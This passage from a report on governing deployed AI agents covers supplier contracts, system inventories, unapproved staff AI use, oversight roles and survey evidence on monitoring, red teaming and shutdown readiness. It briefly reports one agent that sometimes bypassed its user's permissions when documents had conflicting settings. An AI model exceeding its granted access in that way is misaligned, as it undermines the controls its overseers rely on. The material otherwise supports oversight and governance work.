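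GSA's draft also includes a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to PubKGroup. That would be slow for a leak of customers' data, because if the supplier took 72 hours to tell the retailer and the retailer then took the 72 hours the GDPR allows, the privacy authority would hear about the leak after six days. The retailer should ask the supplier to report incidents within 24 hours.

European public authorities also have a template, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). It is a working document, and the Commission states that it isn't an official position. A lighter version covers other AI systems. Both versions cover automatic logging, record-keeping and monitoring throughout the contract, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*.

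A government can refuse to buy from a supplier that rejects its terms, and losing that business will matter to the supplier. A retailer that spends a few thousand euros a month will probably have to accept the provider's standard contract. It can still compare providers' terms before choosing one, ask for a dated model version that won't change, and keep a second, tested model ready to switch to.

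### Systems that nobody listed

All of this applies only to systems the retailer knows it has. Suppose a marketing employee connects a model to the voucher system over a weekend, using the team's shared password. The assistant has no owner and no loss limit, and nobody collects its traces or includes it in the next red team exercise. When a model update goes wrong and staff switch off every assistant on their list, this one keeps issuing vouchers.

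An inventory should prevent this. It should record each system's owner, model, data sources, tools, spending limit and risk tier, and include instructions for switching the system off. Agents that share an underlying system each get their own entry, which also names that system.

Inventories go out of date when they depend on people filling in forms. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers add a new model provider over a weekend, or how an experiment gradually becomes a product feature without anyone registering it. The paper proposes software that reads a company's existing traces and automatically adds any unknown AI system it finds to the inventory. This would catch an experiment that sends its traces to the company's usual tools, but it could miss the marketing employee's assistant, which may not send any.

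The retailer can catch more unlisted assistants by controlling credentials. If it replaces the shared password for the voucher and payment services with a separate key for each system, and staff issue a key only after adding the system to the inventory, an unlisted assistant can't spend money.

Controlling credentials doesn't stop employees from using unapproved chatbots through personal accounts. A retailer's service employee with a long queue may paste a customer's complaint into a chatbot on a phone and ask for a polite reply. The text is then outside the retailer's access controls and deletion schedule. If the customer later asks for her data, the retailer won't know that this copy exists. One participant in the NIST workshops described the problem as "not knowing who's using what systems where".

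ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) recommends looking for unapproved AI use in network traffic, browser records, sign-in logs and expense claims for AI subscriptions. None of these would reveal a free account on an employee's own phone. A ban would probably push more staff onto their own phones, so the better remedy is an approved tool that is at least as convenient and an amnesty for staff who report what they have been using.

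### Running, overseeing and auditing

The head of customer service owns the refund assistant and benefits when it is fast and popular. That person shouldn't also decide whether its error rate is acceptable, so large organisations divide the work among three groups, which auditors often call the three lines.

The first group, here the head of customer service and the engineers, runs the system, fixes faults and keeps losses within the limits. The second group oversees the risk. A risk manager questions the limits, chooses which refunds staff will sample and can block a release. This person needs direct access to the traces and a different boss from the head of customer service. The third group, internal audit, checks the other two and reports to the board.

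An auditor who checks that refunds have audit records could also choose an old alarm and find out who responded. The auditor could then ask the person on duty to switch off refunds in the test copy, and time it.

Dividing the work can also leave parts of it without a clear owner. Splunk, a Cisco-owned vendor of monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT operations staff and engineers. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, reports that 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring, and 42% said their main difficulty in observing AI was that a different team was responsible for it. Splunk profits if companies worry about this, but the second answer is plausible in any firm where one team builds an agent and another has the monitoring dashboards.

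A shop with 12 employees can't divide the work this way. The person who set up its assistant probably also checks it, and may be the only one who understands it.

Close monitoring is also poor value for a smaller shop. The large retailer can check 2,400 refunds a month at €1 each, and two red-team exercises a year add €2,500 a month, for a total of about 25 cents for each of its 20,000 monthly refunds. A shop that issues 2,000 refunds a month could have a person approve every one for €2,000, less than the cost of the red teaming alone. It should do that and let the assistant only prepare the refunds.

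If the small shop does let the assistant pay refunds, it should require two people to approve any increase in the refund cap. It could also pay an outside specialist, who has no reason to hide faults, to review the records for one day each quarter. The specialist won't find every fault, and at €500 a day the reviews would cost €2,000 a year.

### Why organisations monitor less than they could

Rao and colleagues recorded several barriers that a better list of duties wouldn't remove. The first is poor visibility. Deployers said they couldn't see what outside applications did with their data. Some researchers argue that rigorous evaluation needs access to the inside of a model, which the provider is unlikely to give the retailer.

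Companies also share little of what they know, partly for good reasons. Logs can contain personal data that a company cannot legally share, and it may have promised its business customers confidentiality. Other reasons are less respectable. Participants mentioned a lack of incentives to report incidents, and some firms would rather keep embarrassing information private. There is no central body to report to, and incident databases use different criteria. If thieves found the gift-message trick at another shop first, the retailer would probably learn of it only after losing money itself.

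Cost is another barrier, especially for agents that work on long tasks and for checks that need a person. A shortage of qualified staff is also a barrier, and one participant warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". Another participant described waiting months for approval of field studies that were exempt from human-subjects rules.

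The incentives are harder to fix than the budget. Participants said that suppliers had little reason to build monitoring features unless customers would pay for them, and that companies felt pressure to release products quickly. They also mentioned Goodhart's law, which here means that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to improve it. If the head of customer service earns a bonus for keeping the number of recorded wrong refunds low, the easiest way to earn it is to look for wrong refunds less often. This is one reason why the risk manager should be the one to choose the sample.

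### What organisations report doing

The most detailed academic evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of which described agents in pilot or full use.

Their best-known figure is that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". The survey asked people to select any methods built into their system that gave them confidence in its outputs, so someone could select human evaluation without depending primarily on it. Only 31 people answered, and 23 of them selected it. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The human evaluation category also combined expert review with citation checking, crowdsourced ratings and manual red teaming, so the figure doesn't measure how many teams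 attack their own agents. About half of the 31 used a judge model.

Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no fixed set of test cases and relied on user feedback, A/B tests and monitoring. Every team that used a judge model also had people review answers. In two cases, experts reviewed the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Six teams limited their agents to reading data. One team gave its agent the same permissions as its user, but the agent could sometimes bypass them when documents had conflicting settings.

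Pan and colleagues also asked people to rank five areas by importance for development and deployment. Of the 29 who answered, 11 ranked "core technical performance" first and one ranked "transparency and governance" first. Core technical performance combined reliability with speed, scale and computing costs, and security was part of "system integration and validation", so the answers don't show how teams rank security against reliability.

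The participants came largely from the researchers' networks and had agents in use, so teams whose agents failed early are mostly missing. Practice may also have changed in the year since.

The 2026 surveys are larger but less detailed. ISACA (2026), a professional association that sells training in AI auditing and security, polled more than 3,400 people who work in auditing, security, privacy and related fields. Asked how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% didn't know and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% said their organisation had a documented shutdown process that it tested regularly. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* gives the share who didn't know whether they had a documented process as 39%.

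These are percentages of people, not organisations. A privacy officer who doesn't know how to stop an agent may work with an engineer who does. Still, many of these respondents ought to know, given their jobs. Another 20% didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm.

In ISACA's poll, 36% of respondents said people approve most AI actions before they happen. This is consistent with the 74% in the academic study, because a company can review an agent's work without approving each action in advance.

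Vendor surveys suggest that many inventories of AI applications are incomplete. Larridin's *New Study Shows C-Suite Leaders Highly Confident in AI ROI* reports that 38% of more than 350 senior leaders at large companies had a full list of the AI applications in use. Optro surveyed over 800 risk and IT decision-makers and found that a quarter of organisations had comprehensive visibility into employees' AI use. Both firms sell products for this problem. Also, a manager who claims to have a complete list may not know what is missing from it.

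IBM, which sells security software, sponsors a yearly study of companies that have had a data breach. The 2026 edition covers 602 of them. ComplexDiscovery compares their controls with those in the previous year's sample:

| Control | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Red teaming | 22% | 25% |

Each year's sample contains different companies, so a fall from 45% to 38% doesn't mean any company dropped its approval process. Security incidents involving unapproved AI affected 43% of the 2026 sample, up from 20%. Only 19% reported that their governance and security teams worked together on AI.

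Summaries of the study disagree about what the widely quoted 68% without an AI governance policy is a percentage of. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) applies the figure to companies that had an AI-related incident, while ComplexDiscovery and Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) both apply it to the whole sample. ComplexDiscovery reports that nearly half of the 68% were still writing a policy.

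### Do these practices reduce incidents?

None of these surveys provides the data to answer that. Pan and colleagues studied how teams build and check agents, not how often the agents cause harm, and ISACA and Splunk asked mainly about practices and opinions in their polls.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) found that breaches cost an average of $4.99 million. Companies that managed identities and access well had costs about $226,000 (4.5%) lower. But ComplexDiscovery points out that the study looks at each factor separately and doesn't establish causes. Such companies may also have had better staff or larger budgets. And because every company in the study had a breach, it can't show whether a practice such as red teaming prevents breaches.

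A better study would assign practices to firms at random. Suppose 10% of similar firms have a serious incident each year, and monthly sampling with regular red teaming would halve that. Researchers would need about 430 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few firms would agree to go without these practices, though researchers could stagger the start dates so that every firm adopts them eventually.

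They would also have to account for incidents that firms don't notice. Say a firm has 20 incidents a year and notices 30% of them, so it records six. Better monitoring cuts the true number to 12, but the firm now notices 90% of them and records about 11. Its recorded incidents almost double even though it has fewer incidents. For refunds, outside reviewers could avoid this problem by checking a random sample of payments in both groups in the same way, regardless of what the firms' own staff had found.
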